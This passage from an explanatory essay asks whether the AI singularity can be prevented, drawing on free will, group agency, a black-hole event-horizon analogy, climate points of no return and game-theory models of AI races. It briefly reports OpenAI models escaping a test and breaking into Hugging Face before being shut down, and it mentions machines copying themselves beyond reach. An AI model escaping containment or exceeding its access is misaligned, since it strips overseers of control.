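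The philosopher David Lewis had a different objection. Suppose determinism is true and he keeps his hand down during a vote at a department meeting. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been at least slightly different. That doesn't mean raising his hand would have caused the difference. Lewis argued that his opponents confuse these two claims, and that only the causal claim would give him an absurd power over the past. But even the weaker claim is hard to believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, and incompatibilists dominate the current literature on the question.

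Even if van Inwagen is right, his argument gives nobody a reason to stop resisting AI in particular. If determinism is true, it applies to every event, not just the singularity. People still couldn't infer from it what the future contains, and that future might include a treaty. People who negotiate a treaty need the outcome to depend on their decisions, and it can in a deterministic world, just as a spacecraft's engines change its course while obeying the laws of physics. The stronger kind of free will matters more for whether anyone deserves blame if a disaster happens.

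### Whether humanity can choose

Even if every person has free will, there may be nobody who can choose for everyone. For most purposes there is no single agent called "we", although "Can we stop it?" sounds like a question put to one.

Some groups are agents. Christian List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises the case he and Philip Pettit made in *Group Agency* (2011) that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and aims to groups as well as to their members, though group agency still has its foundations in individuals. Pettit explains what any agent needs by describing a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot has to register each bottle's size, distance and direction and adjust its movements to match. A company or a government can do something similar when staff report on the situation, a board or cabinet settles on a policy, and other staff carry it out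 and correct it when it fails, but nobody does this for humanity as a whole.

The philosopher Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that a group can have abilities without being an agent. Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, so together they are able to play a duet, even if they have never met. A mob can storm a building although no member could do it alone. By Collins's definition, such a group can produce an outcome if each member is able to play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would "robustly secure" it. "Robustly" rules out flukes, so fifty random philosophers are not able to all hit the bull's eye at darts, because even if everyone aimed well, somebody would almost certainly miss.

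By this definition, everyone on Earth who can touch their nose is able to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. They are very unlikely to do it, but they might if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Collins includes such cases so that people cannot claim to be unable to do something when they are only unwilling. Humanity can also avoid machine superintelligence in this sense, because everyone able to work on it could do something else, and if they all did, nobody would build it.

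That is a weak kind of "can", because it leaves open how everyone would come to do so. Collins also argues that groups like humanity cannot make decisions. If every person separately decides to halt climate change, there are billions of decisions and no further decision by humanity. Debate doesn't change this, since each person who is persuaded still makes up their own mind. To make practical use of the collective "can", people need a way to settle on one pattern and keep to it, such as an institution that decides for them or promises that depend on one another.

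Collins discusses an example of such promises from the philosopher David Velleman. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Then I will". Velleman thinks the two have settled together what both will do. Collins doubts that a group can decide anything this way without a shared commitment to a consistent set of beliefs and aims. "We will pause if you will" has the same form, but for preventing superintelligence it hardly matters whether the exchange counts as a group decision, as long as both sides keep their word.

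Humanity also doesn't have to become a single agent to avoid the singularity. The fewer organisations that can build the most capable systems, the fewer have to agree not to build a superintelligence, and companies and governments are the kind of group that List and Pettit say can make choices. Most people aren't building one, so they wouldn't have to change what they do.

### When the belief makes itself true

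People who think nothing they do will matter have little reason to act. If enough of them think this about the singularity, nobody resists it, it arrives, and they seem to have been right. In Chrysippus's terms, the singularity and the resignation would be fated together. Similarly, governments that expect their rivals to race may race too for that reason alone.

Believing that something is coming can also lead people to resist it. If you think a baseball is going to hit you, you duck, unless you also think that ducking won't help. "The singularity is coming" can be a warning, and it discourages resistance only when it means that resistance is useless.

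Discouraging claims appear in both public debate and political hearings. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that they present the arrival of human-level AI as the natural course of history. Altman's essay describes how people learned to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, then moves on to AI as if one followed from the other. In the United States Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, William Dally of Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses those hearings, finds that Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same reasoning to conclude that a pause was not feasible. Other witnesses, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one. The hearings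 show that politicians use the argument, but Blumenthal might have opposed a pause for other reasons and cited inevitability because it was convenient.

Evidence about the public is mixed. *When the future feels foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) describes young people who see AI as inevitable and overpowering, and who feel less able to influence the future. They may instead believe that AI is unstoppable because they already feel powerless. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that researchers in Vienna and Munich found a causal link between believing more strongly that AI destroys jobs and taking less part in political debates about future technology. But someone can believe that AI destroys jobs and still believe that governments could stop it.

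An American survey experiment gives some reason to doubt that such messages have much effect. Menon and Zhang told some adults that human-level AI might be only a few years away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that these adults expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Again, the match is imperfect, because they were told that AI might arrive soon, not that it was unstoppable.

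A better experiment would give everyone the same account of the dangers, then tell a random half that nobody can stop the technology and the other half that governments could. The researchers would need to measure what people did over the following months, such as calling their representatives or giving money to a campaign, because people can express opinions without acting on them. They should also include officials and AI researchers, whose fatalism may matter more than that of thousands of voters.

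Suppose researchers told half of a survey's participants that nobody could stop AI, and 3% of that half then called their representatives, compared with 6% of the other half. That would show that the belief discourages resistance. But the belief would be self-fulfilling only if the missing calls could have changed the outcome, which a survey can't establish. The best evidence for that would come from technologies that people once thought unstoppable but later stopped.

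## The spacecraft near an event horizon, and what a point of no return is

People may wait too long to stop something they could once have stopped. The usual analogy is a spacecraft near a black hole. Far from the black hole, the crew can steer wherever they like, but the closer they get, the more thrust they need to escape. Once they cross the event horizon, the boundary inside which nothing can escape, their engines can't save them. If the technological singularity is like the singularity at the centre of a black hole, people may still have time to turn away, or they may already have crossed the boundary without noticing.

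### Two uses of the horizon

Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, suggest that people chose the word "singularity" more because of black holes than because of the mathematical term. They describe two features of a black hole's horizon: nobody outside can observe what happens inside, and nothing inside can leave. They apply only the first to human affairs, reasoning that if people cannot understand superintelligent minds, nobody can predict what happens after such minds appear. In his 2016 report, Eden compared the arrival of superintelligence to the horizon as a whole, including its role as "a point of no return".

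Being unable to turn back does not imply being unable to predict what is ahead, or vice versa. A parachutist who has jumped cannot return to the aeroplane but knows roughly where they will land, while a driver in thick fog can stop despite not seeing the road ahead. So even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, people may still be able to refuse to build one, and the uncertainty may be a good reason to refuse.

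Eden's comparison also doesn't address whether people can prevent the arrival of superintelligence, if that arrival is the horizon. A crew falling into a black hole crosses the horizon some time before it reaches the singularity. For the comparison to cover prevention, the horizon has to be a moment before superintelligence arrives, the last one at which prevention would still work.

### What the crew can do

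Suppose the black hole has the mass of a billion Suns. Its horizon then has a radius of about 3 billion kilometres, slightly more than the distance from the Sun to Uranus. To hang motionless at a distance *r* from the centre, a ship needs an acceleration of

*a* = *GM* / (*r*² √(1 − *r*ₛ/*r*)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the hole and *r*ₛ is the radius of the horizon. *GM*/*r*² is Newton's law of gravity. The square root comes from Einstein's theory, and it makes little difference until the ship is close to the horizon. At twice the horizon's radius the ship needs about 5,400 m/s², or 550 times the Earth's gravity. At 1.01 times the radius it needs about 150,000 m/s², and at 1.0001 times about 1.5 million. At the horizon itself the square root is zero, so no finite acceleration is enough.

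Newton's law alone gives a finite value of about 15,000 m/s² at the same distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* explains that John Michell and Pierre-Simon Laplace noticed in the eighteenth century that a body could be dense enough to keep light from escaping. Light from its surface would fall back, but a rocket could still leave if it kept its engines firing. Under relativity, a rocket cannot leave a black hole, because it would have to travel faster than light.

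A real ship's last chance to escape comes before the horizon, and the weaker its engines, the further out that is. A crew who can stand only three times the Earth's gravity can hover no closer than about 23 times the horizon's radius. Any closer, they fall in unless they pick up enough sideways speed to miss the hole.

The crew would notice nothing special as they crossed. In free fall, they could feel only the difference between the pull on their feet and the pull on their heads, which at this horizon is about 20 billionths of a metre per second squared, far too small to notice. A black hole with the mass of ten Suns, though, would tear them apart before they reached its horizon. *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, in The Week, reports that Bostrom applied the idea of an unnoticed crossing to AI. Someone falling into a black hole will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off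 for ever, while everything seems the same as before.

Better instruments would not solve the problem. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will never escape, so its position depends on what falls in later. Suppose a shell of matter as heavy as the hole is closing in from all sides. When it arrives, the hole will be twice as heavy and its horizon twice as wide. A crew at one and a half times the old horizon's radius may have engines strong enough to escape the old hole. But if the shell is about to pass them, they are already inside the new horizon, because even light sent outwards at that moment would never escape. The crew could not detect the shell from its pull on their ship, because a spherical shell exerts no net gravity on anything inside it.

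Inside the horizon the crew cannot hover or leave, and moving towards the centre is as unavoidable as moving towards tomorrow. But they can still affect how long they have. In *No Way Back*, Lewis and Kwan (2007) calculated the effect of firing a rocket after crossing, for a crew falling straight in who could survive the forces. If the crew fell from rest a long way off and never fired, they would have about 1 hour 50 minutes between this hole's horizon and its singularity. Firing outwards for the right length of time and then coasting would bring them closer to the maximum of about 4 hours 20 minutes. Firing for too long would lose them time again.

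The result means that struggling inside a black hole can lengthen the fall, contrary to a popular belief that it only shortens it. *Prolonging The Inevitable* (2024) calls this belief the "stop squirming" fallacy. The belief misapplies a theorem that free fall between two given events takes the longest time by the traveller's own clock. The theorem doesn't apply here because a crew who fire their engines reach the singularity at a different event from a crew who don't.

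If avoiding the singularity includes delaying it, even a crew inside the horizon can do something worthwhile, so whether it is too late depends on the crew's goal.

### A definition

A point of no return is the latest date on which people could start the strongest feasible action and still have at least an agreed probability of meeting a target. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability of meeting the target if that action starts at time *t*, and let *p* be the lowest probability people will accept. If waiting always lowers *q*(*t*), the point of no return is the last *t* for which *q*(*t*) ≥ *p*.

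The event horizon is an extreme case. The target is to escape, "feasible" means any thrust that physics allows, and the chance of success drops to zero at the boundary. In human affairs the chance usually declines gradually, and people have to choose *p*.

An invented example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose everyone agrees that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, a 33 per cent chance before 2032 and a 50 per cent chance before 2034. Suppose the strongest feasible action is a treaty that takes five years to negotiate and put into force, and then works perfectly. For a 90 per cent chance of preventing superintelligence, talks had to start by the beginning of 2025. For a 67 per cent chance they must start by the beginning of 2027, and for an even chance by the beginning of 2029. In December 2026 the first date has passed and the other two have not.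 If governments could complete the treaty in two years, all three dates would be three years later and none would have passed.

Climate scientists sometimes use "point of no return" to describe the state of the planet. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) distinguishes it from a "tipping level", the amount of human influence on the climate that would cause a particular consequence if it lasted long enough. Beyond the point of no return, that consequence will follow even if people reduce their influence. Since oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the world can exceed the tipping level for a while and still recover.

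There could be a similar gap with AI. The world might have enough chips and know-how to produce a superintelligence in six years if work went on as usual, and still be able to stop in the third year. It would be past the tipping level but not past the point of no return. Someone who shows that current trends lead to superintelligence has shown only that the world is past the tipping level.

### The definition at work

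Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated how late people could start cutting carbon dioxide emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below 1.5 °C or 2 °C, compared with the late nineteenth century. They built a simple model that reproduces the average and spread of many large climate simulations, and ran it thousands of times with random variation.

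They considered three strengths of action. In the moderate one, the share of energy from clean sources rises by 2 percentage points a year, and in the fast one by 5. Starting from 14 per cent, the share would reach 100 per cent in about 43 years at the moderate rate and 17 at the fast one. They included the extreme one, which ends all emissions overnight, as a physical limit. Even the moderate course was ambitious, since the clean share had risen by only about half a point in the decade to 2015.

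The latest starting dates, if nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air, are:

| Action | 1.5 °C, 67% chance | 1.5 °C, 95% chance | 2 °C, 67% chance | 2 °C, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2018 | Already too late | 2035 | 2022 |
| Fast | 2027 | 2016 | 2045 | 2032 |
| Extreme | 2034 | 2022 | 2051 | 2038 |

A single climate model therefore gives dates for the point of no return from before 2016 to 2051. Moving from moderate to fast action adds about ten years, and accepting 2 °C instead of 1.5 °C adds about sixteen or more. The accepted risk matters just as much, since moderate action must start by 2026 for a 90 per cent chance of meeting the 2 °C target but can wait until 2040 for an even chance. Removing a lot of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century would add another six to ten years in most cases.

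The chance of staying below 2 °C falls gradually around these dates, from 67 per cent if moderate action starts in 2035 to 47 per cent if it starts in 2040. A government that missed the first date would still have good reason to act quickly, whereas a crew that has crossed the event horizon can only prolong its survival by a few hours.

The dates also depend on the model's assumptions. Aengenheyster and colleagues checked the temperature only in 2100, so warming could exceed the limit before or after that year. They treated gases other than carbon dioxide very roughly, and thought their dates might be a little too optimistic. Measuring from an eighteenth-century baseline adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far. The last date for moderate action to have an even chance of meeting the 1.5 °C target then moves from 2022 to 2016.

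The most important assumption is about what is feasible, which climate models cannot determine. The extreme dates are correct if "feasible" means physically possible, but no government will switch off every power station, car and furnace that burns fossil fuel in one day. The physical point of no return may be decades later than the political one.

The same ambiguity affects claims about AI, and estimates of its point of no return would be much less reliable. Climate scientists have a well-tested relation between emissions and warming, but there is no comparable relation between, say, a compute cap (a legal limit on the arithmetic used to train one AI model) and the date of superintelligence. Anyone who gives a date for AI's point of no return should state the target, the chance of success they consider acceptable and the action they think governments could take, but few people do.

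### "We are past the event horizon"

The most quoted claim of this kind opens Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." It could mean that nobody can now prevent superintelligence, or only that rapid progress has begun.

The rest of the essay mostly supports the second meaning. Altman wrote that the least likely part of the work was already done, that scientists were reporting that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that AI would help to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He added that the economic value AI creates has set off a growing build-out of the infrastructure to run it. Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, explained in *Past the event horizon?* that people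 in the field use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and he read Altman's sentence that way.

To claim irreversibility, Altman would have had to say what would happen if people tried to stop, and he doesn't discuss that in the essay. He did write that society had to decide the broad limits within which people use AI, and that the world should start discussing them soon. But he could write that and still believe that people can steer the singularity but not prevent it, so it doesn't rule out the stronger reading. His later remarks don't rule it out either. He said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived and in December that it was still to come, which doesn't fit the metaphor, because a ship cannot go from the centre of a black hole back to the approach. His December call for limits on self-improvement suggests that he thinks people still have some control, but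 he may have changed his mind since 2025.

Altman's metaphor fits one part of the physics. He found the approach to superintelligence "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and a crew crossing the horizon of a large black hole would notice nothing unusual. But a crew far from any horizon would notice nothing unusual either, so the feeling is not evidence for or against having passed a point of no return.

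Elon Musk had used the same image a few months earlier. According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*, he posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" shortly after an international AI summit in early 2025. His later posts suggest that he was describing a stage of progress rather than a last moment to turn back. In early 2026, when AI agents began posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, he called it "just the very early stages of the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. In July, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

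Musk made a clearer claim about irreversibility in a 2023 television interview, which the Washington Examiner also quotes. He said that governments usually regulate only after something terrible has happened, and that with AI this might be too late because "the AI would be in control at that point". He was warning that a future loss of control to AI would make the change irreversible, and people can check whether that loss has happened. It had not happened in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was able to shut the models down, as the technology analyst Brian Jackson pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

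Fast progress can feel like a point of no return. In the Live Science article *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that from any position on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 32 times larger in five years, whether you start counting in 1990 or 2026. No point on the curve is special, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is not evidence that we are. Altman opened his essay by announcing that we are past the horizon, and later in it he made the same observation about the curve.

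### Many pilots

The crew of a spacecraft cannot change a black hole's pull, whereas the pull towards superintelligence comes from people, who invest, hire, build data centres and worry about rivals. A ship hanging near a black hole falls in if its crew do nothing, but superintelligence would not arrive if everyone working on AI did nothing. In that respect, the AI companies are more like ships flying towards the hole under their own power.

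The essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* accepts that a superintelligence, like an event horizon, might be impossible to recognise in time, but still calls the singularity "demonstrably avoidable", because people could disconnect the internet, cut the power to the supercomputers or destroy them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, similarly wrote that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to" and that greed is the main reason we don't.

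Both are right about the physical point of no return, at least until a machine can protect its own power supply or copy itself beyond reach. But their solution is like ending all emissions overnight. It shows that the ship has a powerful enough engine, not that anyone would use it. Marcus's "we" also refers to many pilots, each with their own controls, and one who turns back is still not safe, because a superintelligence built by somebody else would affect everyone.

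For a single pilot, the pull can therefore be as real as gravity. A company director who says that the race is beyond anyone's control may be right that they cannot control it alone, even if all the companies together could.

A better comparison is a black hole that forms without a dense object to start it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if all the stars in the Milky Way drifted towards the centre of the galaxy, they would fall within their joint horizon long before they had to collide. A huge fleet of ships, drawn together only by one another's gravity, could form a black hole in the same way. Every ship that left early would weaken the pull on the rest, and if enough left, no horizon would form. If too few left, the fleet would reach a point after which no ship could leave, even if every pilot wanted to.

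This version allows for a real point of no return, but not one fixed in space. Its date depends on how many pilots turn back and how soon, so it can move earlier or later. A cheaper way of training AI would add ships to the fleet and make the date earlier. A reliable way to inspect data centres might delay it, and so might an accident that made governments willing to take measures they had previously refused to consider. A ship inside an event horizon can never leave, but people who have missed the date for a mild response may still have time for a stronger one, if enough of them are willing to act together.

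## Game theory and laboratory experiments on races and shared dangers

Whether enough pilots turn back depends partly on what each could gain by flying on alone. Researchers can work this out with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, once somebody has put numbers on the prizes and the dangers. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome that is stable, even if everyone dislikes it, because nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

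### Two states and one danger

Suppose each of two states can build a superintelligence or hold back. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 40. If both hold back, each gets 0. But if either of them builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both states 1,000 instead. One state can then expect the following:

| It | Its rival | Expected result | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
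|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p* | 78 | 45 | −120 |
| Builds | Builds | 30(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 30 − 1,030*p* | 9.4 | −21.5 | −176 |
| Holds back | Builds | −40(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = −40 − 960*p* | −59.2 | −88 | −232 |

The 30 in the third row is the average of 100 and −40.

If the rival builds, building beats holding back by (30 − 1,030*p*) − (−40 − 960*p*) = 70 − 70*p*, which is positive unless disaster is certain. The danger exists either way, so a state that holds back alone only gives up its chance of the prize. A race is therefore stable at every level of danger in this example.

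Mutual restraint, worth 0 to each state, beats a mutual race, worth 30 − 1,030*p*, when *p* is above 30/1,030, or about 2.9 per cent. But each state is still tempted to build while the other holds back, because building alone is worth more than 0 until *p* reaches 100/1,100, or about 9.1 per cent.

Below 2.9 per cent, both states build and both prefer this to mutual restraint. Between 2.9 and 9.1 per cent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Above 9.1 per cent, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Mutual restraint and mutual building are then both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

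Vinge's argument that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first fits the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, however, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does not want to build. How much trust it needs depends on the danger. If the danger is 20 per cent, holding back leaves a state 120 better off than building if the rival also holds back, and 56 worse off if the rival builds, so it should hold back if it is more than 32 per cent sure that the rival will too. If the danger is 10 per cent, holding back leaves it only 10 better off or 63 worse off, and it has to be 86 per cent sure.

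One optimistic government is enough to start a race, because each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If one puts the danger at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will build whatever the other does. The second would rather avoid a race, but it will build too because it knows the first will.

Early detection would make restraint easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that starts building gains the full 100 only if its rival stays out. If the rival would notice in time and start its own project, the alternative to mutual restraint is a race between the two, and restraint becomes stable at 2.9 per cent instead of 9.1 per cent.

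All these numbers are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If the loss from disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the assurance game begins at a disaster probability of 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. People who think that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that this would be vastly worse than losing to a rival, therefore need only a small probability of disaster to conclude that both sides could hold back out of self-interest.

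### Trading safety for speed

In the example, the danger is fixed, but racers can also make it worse by hurrying. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking.

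Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when the safety level *s* is µ/(*en*), and no team then wants to change its safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

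Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
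| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes a disaster more likely, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its own to stay ahead. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. If enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than to know only their own, as in the last row.

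This information is about capability. Every team in the model has to build and chooses only how carefully to do it, so the result is not an argument against inspectors who check whether anyone is building at all. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore explains why racers would cut corners, but it does not show whether they would agree to stop.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to the case for racing to build it by accepting that case's premises. The paper assumes that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

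They argued that a government that reasons this way will see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It may attack the data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites them, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman also argued that the advantage can be decisive only if capability jumps very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The builders are also most likely to lose control during a sudden jump. If they keep control, the few people in charge of the machine will have the same overwhelming advantage over their own courts, legislature and voters, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

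They concluded that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, and that treaty inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The worked example supports this, since the confidence a state needs falls from 86 to 32 per cent when the danger doubles.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer not to build. Their argument shows that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race, but not that a state would hold back if it could win unopposed. In the worked example, the thresholds for these two conditions are more than six percentage points apart.

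A lone builder also has more time to be careful. Suppose the danger is 20 per cent in a race but only 5 per cent when one state builds alone. Building alone is then worth 45, mutual restraint 0, holding back while the rival builds −88, and a race −176. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each side wants to go ahead if the other will give way, so mutual restraint is unstable however terrible a race would be. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore holds only if building is dangerous even without a competitor. The threat of attack partly supports this, since an attacker could strike a careful project as easily as a hasty one.

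### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be for self-interested states to pause. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI is safe if it wins anyway.

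The choice depends on four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. Both states bear it, whoever built the machine.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- σ is the uncertainty about what building a superintelligence takes. The larger it is, the less a given lead or burst of speed affects who wins.

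For each state there is one value of *C* above which it prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and a higher one above which it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds:

| *W* | σ | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing pays even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |
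| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |

In the first row, two equal states will both race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

Uncertainty lowers the thresholds because racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A state that races against an equal that has paused wins 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68 per cent when it is 0.2. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds, so a government could make a pause easier to reach by convincing its rivals that they would share in the benefits if they lost.

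In a lopsided race, the leader is willing to pause at a lower *C* than the laggard. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both states behave alike, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing against the paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.7, because hurrying is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Above 3.7, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Two equal states would need *C* to be above 8.9 before they could stop worrying about trust, which makes a close race the hardest to stop.

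The 15 per cent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers, in which median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent and estimates for lesser catastrophes are higher. If the risk from racing is 5 per cent instead, the first threshold in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It does not rise further because speed and risk are the same thing in the model, so a racer that takes less risk also gains less time. In reality, a state might find a shortcut that is both fast and fairly safe, and would then be more tempted to take it.

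The model also rests on an optimistic assumption about what a pause achieves. Two states that pause still compete, and one of them eventually builds a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. Such a pause delays and steers the singularity but doesn't prevent it. If no amount of extra time would make a superintelligence safe, the choice that matters is whether to build one at all, and the model leaves that choice out.

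A government that took the 15 per cent seriously and thought that losing control could mean extinction would surely put *C* above 1.6, and probably above 8.9, in which case it should pause alone. Yet Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, so governments either think the danger is much smaller or are not reasoning as the model assumes. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising. These show growing concern, but a concerned government may still be unwilling to give up a lead. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, though anyone can check the formulas.

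The model also treats each state as one person making one decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party plays a separate game to stay in power, and may prefer a policy that looks good by the next election to one that keeps the country safe for decades.

### Reaching a target together

Experiments can show whether people act like the rational players in game-theory models. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised a game about a danger that a group can avert only together. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the version, that they would all lose it.

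If every player gave a fair share of €20, each kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep €4 when the chance of disaster was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Reaching the target therefore left players clearly better off only when disaster was very likely. Even then, only about half of the groups succeeded, and most groups in the experiment as a whole failed.

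The prisoner's dilemma does not fully explain these failures. If the other five players give exactly €100 in total, the sixth does much better by adding the last €20 than by keeping it. But each player can hope that somebody else will make up a shortfall, or fear giving money to a group that will fail anyway. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 per cent version with the same rules, and every group reached the target. The success rate in one laboratory is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another.

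*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped by keeping willing players contributing when the group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) separately tested the effects of not knowing how bad a disaster will be and not knowing how much effort will prevent it. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game.

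Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group and another €20 that they couldn't spend. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. An equal share of the 150 was 15 chips per student, which cost €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

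When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups in ten avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel decided it afterwards, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen had bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

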